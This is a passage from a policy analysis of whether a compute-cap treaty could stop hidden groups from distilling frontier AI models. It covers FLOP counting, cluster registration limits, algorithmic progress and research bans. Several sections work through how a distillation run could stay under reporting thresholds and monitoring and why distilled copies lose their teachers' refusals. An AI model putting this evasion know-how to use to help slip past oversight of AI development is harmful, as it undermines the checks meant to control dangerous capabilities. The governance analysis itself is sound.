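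The gap is wider for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A test of visual and spatial reasoning, based on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, showed a lag of about seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, on cyber tasks only. The lag has also changed over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up.

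A lag of a few months can go with a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined measure, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. L in the lag model was therefore 3.4 months, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already 9 points ahead, at 60. Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of open models, whose developers can train on similar questions. Comparisons on private tests have suggested a gap almost twice as large, although some of the difference may come from hosting services that run open models badly.

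These lags reflect everything a company does to build its models, including its own research and large clusters, and distillation is only part of that. Epoch AI estimates that several other leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as much as DeepSeek-R1 or somewhat more. At two years for every 10^24 FLOP, sixteen H100s would need roughly eight to twelve years to train each one.

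Kimi K2.5 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. It came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, on about an eleventh of the training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right. Distillation may explain some of the saving and better algorithms the rest, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. Mediafax reports that Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model design. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise treats distillation as one of several methods that together make China a faster follower.

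A four-month lag is therefore a poor guide to how fast a hidden group could copy a frontier model, but it does show where the group would start, since anyone can download these open-weight models. If a halt began with open-weight models four months behind the frontier in general ability and six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, a hidden group would only have to make up that difference, to the extent that its hardware could train such large models.

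### Why safeguards stay behind

Companies use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run separate programs that screen questions and answers, and their staff close the accounts of people who break the rules. A model distilled from the original's answers comes without the screening or the account closures.

A student model could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data included examples of the teacher refusing them. A distiller who wants a mathematics model has no reason to collect such examples, and one who wants help building a weapon would delete them. The student starts with whatever refusals its base model had, but training even on harmless reasoning problems tends to weaken those. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI companies, warns that copying core capabilities without the matching safety measures raises the risk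 of misuse.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, put the asymmetry into symbols. Let K(M) be the useful capabilities of a model M and G(M) the properties that keep it under control, such as consistent refusals, and let Δ measure the difference between two models. For a teacher T and a student S, the worrying case is

Δ(K(S), K(T)) is small, but Δ(G(S), G(T)) is not small.

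Wei and Shu propose designing models so that a student cannot come close in K without also coming close in G. They offer a theory and hypotheses to test but no experiments, so for now a student can still come close in K alone.

In CTGT's experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions, across 76 pairs. Yu and colleagues trained American open-weight models on its answers about finance, and the students became better at finance but no more censored than before. This is expected, since financial problems rarely touch on censored political topics. By the same logic, a model trained on a cautious teacher's answers to harmless questions would probably not learn the teacher's caution.

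A teacher's refusals still limit what a student can learn from it. If the teacher will not explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the student gets no examples of that explanation and has to work it out from related knowledge. OpenAI's experiment suggests that related knowledge helps a lot in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Biology may be different, since instructions for a dangerous procedure can depend on particular facts that harmless answers leave out. In either field, the student's owner decides what it will refuse, so a copy with four-fifths of its teacher's ability and no refusals could help an attacker more than the teacher would.

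### What sets the size of the gap

None of these experiments varied the teacher, the base model and the student's size together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes to the gap. Size has the largest measured effect. DeepSeek's students all had the same teacher and training data, but their mathematics scores ranged from 29% to 73%. Most of that difference was between models of up to 14 billion weights, and going from 14 to 32 billion added only three points. The quality of the base model had a smaller effect in the same table, but a good base was enough for a student to match one twice its size.

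In OpenAI's study, exact traces added 8 to 10 points at the largest budget but lowered the student's ExploitBench score by about 4 points at a small budget. The round of reinforcement learning added 12 to 29 points at the largest budget, more than the traces did. The teacher's strength made no visible difference in CTGT's finance test. It probably matters most on problems that the student cannot solve even after many attempts, where only a stronger model can supply a correct solution to learn from.

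Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes of memory for each weight, so a hidden group's sixteen H100s could easily hold a student of 30 billion weights, but could only just hold one of 70 billion. Students in that range kept nine-tenths of R1's exam scores. That result is a poor guide to how much of a 2026 frontier model's ability to manage long, varied projects a student would keep, because DeepSeek's tests didn't measure that ability and small models have less room for broad knowledge. On long or varied work, the group's own ceiling K would therefore probably be well below F(H), the halt-date frontier. On a chosen skill whose answers a program can check, K could come close to F(H), and reinforcement learning might push it higher.

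## Would a cap on training compute catch a distillation run?

The MIRI draft limits the FLOP in a training run and the size of an unregistered cluster. A small group could typically distill a student of about 30 billion weights without exceeding either limit. It could not train the student's base model within those limits, though, and much of the cap's value against distillation comes from that restriction.

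### Counting the FLOP

Regulators can count training compute in two ways and check one against the other. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe both. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 20% to 60% for language models. Scher and colleagues assume 50% and an 8-bit number format called FP8, in which an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s then deliver

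16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

which explains the week, ten weeks and two years that such a cluster needs to reach the draft's three limits. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 20% utilisation, 10^22 FLOP would take 18 days. Working in 8 bits speeds up a run without making it look smaller, because the draft's counting rule takes either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

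The other method needs no information about chips. It uses a common rule of thumb, which counts six operations per training token for each weight active on that token. Reading the token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working backwards to find how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight.

Suppose that a distiller has collected 16 million exchanges with a frontier model, which is the scale of copying that Anthropic has reported, and that each exchange runs to 2,000 tokens (an illustrative length). That makes 32 billion tokens. One pass through them with a student of 32 billion weights, all active, costs

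6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

This run is below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and sixteen H100s would finish it in four and a half days. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, this one would cost about $6,000, not counting fees for the teacher model's answers.

Pre-training the same student from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the prohibited level and about 470 times the compute of the distillation run.

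| Run | Tokens | FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of 32 billion weights, 800,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens | 4 billion | 8 × 10^20 | 14 hours | No oversight |
| Student of 32 billion weights, 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 32 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 4.5 days | No oversight |
| Student of 32 billion weights, 16 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens | 160 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 22 days | Report and approval |
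| Student of 70 billion weights, 16 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens | 160 billion | 7 × 10^22 | 7 weeks | Report and approval |
| Pre-training of a model with 32 billion weights | 15 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 5.8 years | Prohibition |

The results depend on the token lengths, which are assumptions. The 10,000-token rows represent data that includes long reasoning. A second pass through the data would double the compute of any student run, taking the 6 × 10^21 run just over the reporting line. Erben and colleagues report that hardware-based and model-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 cases, so a run this close to the line could fall on either side depending on the counting method. Reinforcement learning after the distillation would add more compute. Still, none of the student runs in the table reaches the 10^23 prohibition on post-training, while pre-training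 uses far more compute than the draft permits.

### Base models and the limit on post-training

The cap therefore restricts the pre-training of base models but has little effect on distillation into them. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer could lawfully pre-train a new model of 32 billion weights on about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the text in the example. A distiller doesn't need to pre-train a model, because many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are already free to download.

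A halt would at least stop the stock of base models from improving. That would limit how good small students can get, because better base models learn more from the same data, and it is the cap's strongest contribution to the tolerance argument. But the stock is already good enough that a student with 32 billion weights scored nine-tenths as high as DeepSeek-R1 on exams, and whatever companies release before the treaty will stay available under it. MIRI imagined an agreement taking effect one or two years after it proposed the thresholds, and every strong base model released in the meantime raises the starting point for students.

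Scher and colleagues gave post-training its own limit because of models trained before the treaty. If inspectors counted all the FLOP ever spent on a model, every model already above 10^24 would be over the limit, and even a small correction to it would be illegal. If they counted from zero on the day the treaty took effect and applied the general limit, anyone could put another 10^24 FLOP into a model already trained with several times as much.

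DeepSeek-R1 shows how much the second rule would allow. DeepSeek used roughly a fifth of R1's training compute for post-training, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's figure for the whole model is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put post-training at about 8 × 10^23. A limit of 10^24 would let somebody repeat all of that post-training on another model, and the draft's limit of 10^23 would allow about an eighth of it. The lower limit would also catch ordinary work on very large models. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune Llama 3 405B on example answers, which is 1% of the compute used for pre-training but more than three times the draft's limit.

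California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a threshold 300 times as high as the one in the MIRI draft. It would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and otherwise as a derivative of the original, according to the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

Distillation stays under even the lower limit because the teacher has already done the search for solutions. The example student used about 130 times less compute than R1's post-training. The limit therefore obstructs groups trying to discover new abilities at scale but not groups copying existing ones. This is roughly what preventing superintelligence requires, since copying alone takes nobody past the halt-date frontier, but it is the opposite of what preventing misuse requires.

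Even for discovery, a compute cap gives only partial protection. Sixteen H100s can do 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning in 73 days, and FLOP are a poor guide to what post-training achieves. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion weights that went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after training on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. In another case, training on preferred and rejected answers raised the average score of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, from 58.2 to 61.2. This used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute predicts average performance over many tasks weakly, and performance on a single task unreliably.

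This weakens one of the draft's reasons for leaving small runs alone. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. That is true of models trained from scratch, but spending 10^22 FLOP on an existing model that took 10^24 or more to train can produce something much more capable. The draft's prohibitions account for this difference by setting the post-training limit at a tenth of the general one, but its reporting threshold is the same for both. Lowering the reporting threshold for post-training tenfold as well would put it at 10^21 FLOP, which was also Miotti's "Danger Threshold" in 2023. The example run would then need approval, at least formally.

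### Should the teacher's work count?

A distilled model benefits from a great deal of computation that its owner never performed. Erben and colleagues distinguish the computation used to train the teacher model, to generate data with it, and to train the student on that data. The draft's FLOP limits apply only to the last. Counting the others would change the legal status of the example run, as the next table shows. The table uses an invented teacher with 200 billion active weights that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight.

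| Computation that inspectors count | Total | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the student | 6 × 10^21 | No oversight |
| Training of the student, and the teacher's writing if the distiller keeps every answer | 2 × 10^22 | Report and approval |
| Training of the student, and the teacher's writing if the distiller keeps one answer in ten | 1.3 × 10^23 | Prohibition |
| All of this and the teacher's own training | 10^26 | Prohibition |

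The two middle rows describe students trained on the same amount of text. They differ only in the number of discarded answers, which determines whether the run is legal. Erben and colleagues raise this difficulty, noting that no fixed amount of computation corresponds to a synthetic example because distillers filter their data to very different degrees.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model before release. Erben and colleagues, who write in their own names and not the Commission's, nevertheless recommend excluding most of the compute used to generate synthetic data. They would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's weights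 or creates inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training. Text that a teacher model has written once can train any number of models, so under this test it resembles a purchased dataset, and the compute used to produce it isn't counted.

Distillation on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token would count toward the student's training compute, because those probabilities are treated as part of the student's training process. If the teacher does not change, only the compute used to run it counts. This is awkward for a treaty, because the total includes the form of distillation that needs close access to the teacher but leaves out the form that outsiders can carry out through an ordinary account.

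There are good practical reasons for the exclusion. An auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains text written by a model, let alone which model wrote it. Companies keep the amount of compute used for closed models secret, so a customer could not declare it. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training on preferences, contains answers from seventeen models, many of them closed. Counting only data that a company generates for itself would also favour rivals that buy their data.

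These reasons fit the EU's purpose better than a treaty's. The EU uses the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, and the Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses on the basis of its capabilities. A treaty that bans training runs above a threshold has no such fallback for a run that nobody reports. But adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would probably achieve little, because the duty to declare it would fall on the student's developer, who knows least about the figure. The company that runs the teacher knows how much text each customer has collected, and it does the computing in a data centre that monitors would already watch. A duty on that company would control access without any need to count FLOP.

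### Approved methods

Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the treaty's approved list. MIRI expects the list to include methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones, so that a new technique in a declared run would show inspectors that somebody had done forbidden research. Distillation predates the agreement, so it would presumably be on the list. The draft treaty would probably ban research on new ways of distilling that sharply reduce the compute needed for a capable general model.

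Governments could instead leave distillation off the list. The draft's definition of training methods covers data generation, so the technical body could regulate where training data comes from as well as what the training code does. This would burden companies that routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. Enforcement would also depend on inspectors recognising model-written text in the training data they review, and Erben and colleagues give little reason to expect that inspectors could.

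The rule would not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, so it would restrict declared companies but not hidden groups. It would still have some value, because a company with thousands of registered chips could distil a frontier model into a far larger student than sixteen H100s can train, and somebody might then publish or steal that student. The technical body could also test students trained in declared runs, because the draft entitles it to copies of the model during and after training.

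### Memory as well as speed

The registration rule restricts distillation more than its link-speed threshold suggests. Scher and colleagues require registration for any set of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, or with more than their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Ordinary internet connections are slower than that, so private owners are unlikely to create a registrable cluster by accident. But three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would need registration regardless of link speed.

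Scher and colleagues think memory generally matters less than operations per second. That is probably right for pre-training, because two years of computing will deter most people before they run out of memory. But memory matters more for distillation, because it limits ordinary training to about 80 billion weights, while the limit on operations per second allows the example run to finish in less than a week.

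The FLOP count and the memory test differ most for models that use only part of their weights at a time, because the FLOP count barely reflects their total size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. Training it on the 32 billion tokens in the example would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, only slightly more than the student of 32 billion weights and still below the reporting line. Yet ordinary training would need almost 11 terabytes of memory, more than eight times what an unregistered set of chips may have. Chips also differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed, so a rule based on speed alone would let sets of slow, high-memory chips hold much larger models. The memory test protects less against methods that train only a small add-on to the weights.

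If negotiators lowered the registration limit to eight H100s, which Scher and colleagues consider possible, the example run would take nine days instead of four and a half, a delay that would deter hardly anyone from distilling. The lower limit would also cut the memory allowance to 640 gigabytes, enough for ordinary training of a model with at most 40 billion weights. This is a better argument for the lower limit than the delay, because the student's size had the largest measured effect on how much of the teacher's ability it keeps.

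### How low could the limits go?

For the example run to take an unregistered set two years, as long as illegal pre-training would, the registration limit would have to drop to about a tenth of one H100. Many gaming graphics cards are faster than that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Enforcement is already weak at the existing limit. MIRI admits that clusters of sixteen H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. It also says that higher limits would be easier to police, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 on 1,000. It gives this little weight because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. MIRI is confident about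 small clusters partly because a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and somebody might notice it. Investigators would have very little chance of catching a run that lasts four days.

The 1963 treaty that banned other nuclear weapons tests left out underground ones because they were hard to detect. A more modest compute treaty would follow this example, restricting only the training runs that inspectors can find and accepting that small runs will happen. The tolerance argument recommends much the same policy towards distillation, provided the copies are harmless enough.

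A lower reporting threshold could help even without reliable detection. Under the draft, an employee who discovered the example run would have no violation to report. With a threshold of 10^21 FLOP for post-training, the run would be an offence unless approved, and the draft's protections for whistleblowers could apply. But a single H100 passes 10^21 FLOP in about twelve days, so many university projects and small companies would have to hand over their code and data and wait for American and Chinese inspectors. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, which would reduce the burden, but someone would have to process the applications.

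Critics of compute thresholds doubt that lowering them would solve the problem. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to ability, that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that thresholds miss the contribution of better data and optimisation. She is criticising the EU's threshold and a now-revoked American order, but distilled models are a clear example of what she describes. Erben and colleagues reply that regulators can revise the threshold and can catch exceptional small models by their capabilities. They would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP so that officials can concentrate on the ten or twenty most advanced models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and lists as an advantage that they spare small companies, universities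 and individual researchers. A threshold low enough to catch distillation would lose that advantage.

Nobody has yet shown that a cap on training compute would catch distillation runs in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that compute rules in the EU and the United States have relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical check on whether the figures are accurate or whether distillation has kept a model below a threshold. Software that classifies chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Power measurements can reveal a large facility but do not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing.

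Meters built into the chips could change this, since they would count operations on every chip, however small the cluster. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take four more years to spread widely. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and they would not withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Even perfect meters would not stop the example run unless the limits also changed, because the draft allows 6 × 10^21 FLOP of post-training on sixteen unregistered chips.

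## Could capability outside monitored clusters keep rising after a halt?

A group that can copy a frontier model unnoticed can also keep training the copy. The tolerance argument assumes that this further training will not take the group past the halt-date frontier. That could be wrong if a student model surpassed its teacher through reinforcement learning or combined the strengths of several teachers, or if somebody found methods that get more capability from the same chips.

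### Reinforcement learning beyond the teacher

A student that trains only on a teacher's solutions has no examples to learn from for problems the teacher can't solve. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in principle, because the scores don't come from the teacher. If a student happens to find a proof that its teacher never found, and a proof checker accepts it, training makes the student more likely to reason that way again.

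OpenAI's students improved a great deal on cyber tests in this way, though the study did not compare them with their teacher. The companies may already have trained students that surpassed their teachers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3, its 2025 reasoning model, from GPT-4.5, which answers without a long reasoning stage. o3 is much better at mathematics than GPT-4.5. If o3 was partly distilled from it, reinforcement learning took a student well past its teacher, but OpenAI had far more compute for that training than any hidden group would.

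The cost depends on how often the student already succeeds. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. In 200 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

and training can build on that success. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, 200 attempts will almost always produce nothing to learn from. For a student of 32 billion weights that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, making 200 attempts at each of 100,000 problems takes about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need nine days at the speed assumed for training, and probably several times longer in practice, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. A hidden group could afford that. Repeating all of DeepSeek-R1's post-training, at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, would take it some nineteen months.

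Besides compute, the group needs thousands of good problems with automatic checkers. Epoch AI puts the spending of OpenAI and Anthropic on data, including such training environments, in the billions of dollars. Mathematics, programming and much of hacking, where an attack either works or fails, are easy to check by machine, but testing a biological protocol takes a laboratory. A patient group might therefore pass the halt-date frontier in a narrow skill that a program can check, as CTGT's model passed Kimi K3 on a finance test, but stay well behind in most others.

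### Several teachers, and tools

A student model trained on several teachers may beat each of them overall. Suppose a task has a mathematical half and a programming half. One teacher gets the mathematics right 90% of the time and the programming 50%, and another does the reverse, so each completes the whole task 45% of the time. A student that learned to get each half right 85% of the time would complete the task 72% of the time, even though it is worse than the better teacher on each half.

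Merging doesn't take the model past the best existing performance in each subject, since a user who gave each half of the tasks to the stronger teacher would succeed 81% of the time. But it does put abilities that were spread over several companies' services into one model that the group controls. Training on 16 million exchanges from each of three teachers, at 2,000 tokens per exchange, would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or two weeks on sixteen H100s.

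Tools are more of a problem, because they can improve the teachers too. A model often does better if it can run code or search the web, or if a program makes it write several answers and keeps the best. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual post-training innovations of this kind usually improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Many of them don't change the model's weights, so a cap on training doesn't restrict them. A distiller can then train a student to give directly the answers that the teacher found only with tools and many attempts. The frontier could keep rising for a while after the halt as people learned to use the old models better, and the distilled copies would improve with it.

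### Waiting for better algorithms

A hidden group could also wait for algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, a gap of G between what a model takes and what the group can spend closes after

t = log G / log r years.

Sixteen H100s running continuously for a year deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so G is about 1,000. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the largest the MIRI draft would leave unreported, would use about 1/50,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

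| Yearly improvement | Wait before a one-year run on sixteen H100s is enough | Wait before a run of 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 8.6 years | 13.5 years |
| 3× | 6.3 years | 9.8 years |
| 6× | 3.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 10× | 3.0 years | 4.7 years |
| 20× | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 60× | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

The times in the middle column don't include the one-year run. A two-year run would halve the gap, but with growth of 3× a year, that would shorten the wait by less than eight months and add a year of computing.

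Measuring from Grok 4 makes the gap look larger, because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for the capability it got. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 performed about as well a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. Measured from GPT-5, the gap is a factor of 200, which closes in 4.8 years at 3× a year. The gap would be wider if the frontier at the time of the halt were well above both models. Each further factor of ten in compute adds about two years at 3× a year, or seven months at 60×.

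The calculation also assumes that the group trains from scratch on one cluster. A group that starts from a downloaded model is much further along, and a rich state might link many small clusters over the internet. In simulations summarised by MIRI, its researcher Robi Rahman found that hardware costing under $4 billion, spread over sites too small to trigger monitoring, could exceed 10^26 FLOP. At 2025 prices that money would buy about 8,000 sets of sixteen H100s, so the state would have to conceal a lot of sites.

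### Why the estimates disagree

The rate matters more than anything else in the table, and nobody knows it well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates of 3× to 4× a year from three sources, including Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Ho et al. (2024), one of the most cited studies, found 3× a year, but it covered only pre-training and its data ended in 2023. A later study also led by Ho found 6× a year.

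The fastest estimate of algorithmic progress comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a level falls 16× a year on the median line and 60× a year on a weighted average, with weights that the analyst chose by judgement. Rates for single levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year, and the 2× rate is based on two models released five weeks apart.

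Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that wasteful models such as Grok 3 had inflated its estimate. Rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, and one critic withdrew most of that objection. Other doubts remain, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, where this method doesn't count it. The post's overall guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% chance of between 2× and 200×. The critic accepted that 3× was too low and expected somebody to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score by September 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in seven months.

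Epoch AI's essayist estimates 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, and admits that his estimate might change from day to day.

What these rates consist of matters for a treaty. The MIRI post measures catch-up, meaning how soon somebody repeats an existing ability with less compute, and names distillation as one reason catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier. Analysts normally count only the student model's training compute, so a distilled model looks like a large gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, which would count as a gain of more than thirtyfold. Nobody has worked out how much of the 60× comes from distillation. It can't account for all of it, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress.

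The fast estimates are a fair guide to how soon a hidden group could reach the ceiling after a halt, but a poor one to how fast it could rise afterwards, because copying stops helping at the ceiling.

Part of the measured progress may also have depended on ever larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives over 20,000 times less. They estimate overall progress at 2.23× a year, the slowest rate in the table, and attribute most of it to the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Their extrapolation runs five orders of magnitude past their experiments, so it deserves caution. If it holds, a cap that stops training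 runs from growing would also remove some of what has been counted as algorithmic progress.

### How much progress needs large experiments

Hidden researchers would need to test their ideas, but published research suggests that many tests need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates the compute behind the original papers for 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more than eight H100s, half the size of a 16-H100 unregistered cluster. About half also needed no more compute than OpenAI spent training GPT-2, around 10^21 FLOP. The experiments for the first transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, so 16 H100s could run them in about 42 minutes.

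These figures leave out the failed experiments behind each paper and much of the later work of checking that an idea still works at scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. For innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute used also grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

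But that trend comes from laboratories with plenty of chips. Researchers with few chips would run smaller tests, stop them sooner, and look for the kinds of improvement that small tests can find. A quarter of the catalogued innovations needed almost no computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but testing some of them takes many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, which splits one model across chips, took hardware equal to about fifty H100s. The catalogue also leaves out post-training, where a hidden group would probably do most of its work and where experiments have so far tended to need less computation.

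### A ban on research

Because a cap alone would leave this route open, Scher and colleagues would also ban the research. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, the registration limit must fall as fast to give the same protection, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters worry more about sudden advances, which come without warning. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. People also learn from far less data than language models do, which suggests that much better methods are possible.

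The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and also restricts work on decentralised training and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, stays legal. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into a prohibited category and a "controlled" one that may continue under monitoring, and it could move the boundary as the field changed. States could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. The closest precedent the draft cites is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from its creation. It also cites a milder precedent, the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed among themselves to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

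Few people can do frontier work, which would help governments enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and the head of Amazon's advanced AI laboratory said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge budget. Governments could interview such people, track where they work, and pay them to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after 1994.

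Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses informally that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce yearly progress from 10× to about 1.26×, and the thousandfold gap would take thirty years to close instead of three. But a small group would try the most promising ideas first and duplicate less work. If a tenth of the effort still produced a third of the speed, the gap would close in nine years. Either would be a large improvement, but nine years is still short for a halt that might have to last decades.

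### Checking that nobody does the research

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban and sorts out which would work against whom.

| Possible violator | Most useful checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret state project | Whistleblowers, intelligence, short-notice inspections | Research leaves few physical traces, and the site may be military |
| Known AI company | Automated review of code, resident auditors, preserved records | Inspectors must be sure that the reviewing software sees all the code and cannot be fooled |
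| Academics and small independent groups | Interviews, monitoring of publications | A few people with common hardware attract little attention |

Whistleblowing rates best among the detection methods because it needs no new technology and threatens few people's privacy. The draft treaty would give whistleblowers and their families asylum and void any contract that barred them from speaking out. Scher would also consider paying them, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The draft would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection.

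At declared companies, software could scan code and experiment logs and pass on only the suspicious parts, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors' check for unfamiliar methods in declared training runs could catch a group that finds a method in a small secret laboratory and then exploits it on a big declared cluster. It would miss a method that the group both finds and uses in secret, and Scher treats clusters of eight H100s as effectively undetectable.

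Restricting research could do considerable harm to science. General and specific research overlap, because a technique that trains a medical model on less data may do the same for a chatbot. Officials would have to predict what a project might lead to, which researchers themselves do badly. Even well-meaning governments could suppress harmless work by drawing the line badly, and others could use interviews and device monitoring to harass dissidents. Scher acknowledges both dangers. Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing the restrictions with the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is close.

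A state that runs no forbidden programme may still refuse to open its classified laboratories, and its rivals would have no way of knowing whether it was complying. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Inspectors can seize an illegal cluster, but they cannot make a leaked method secret again.

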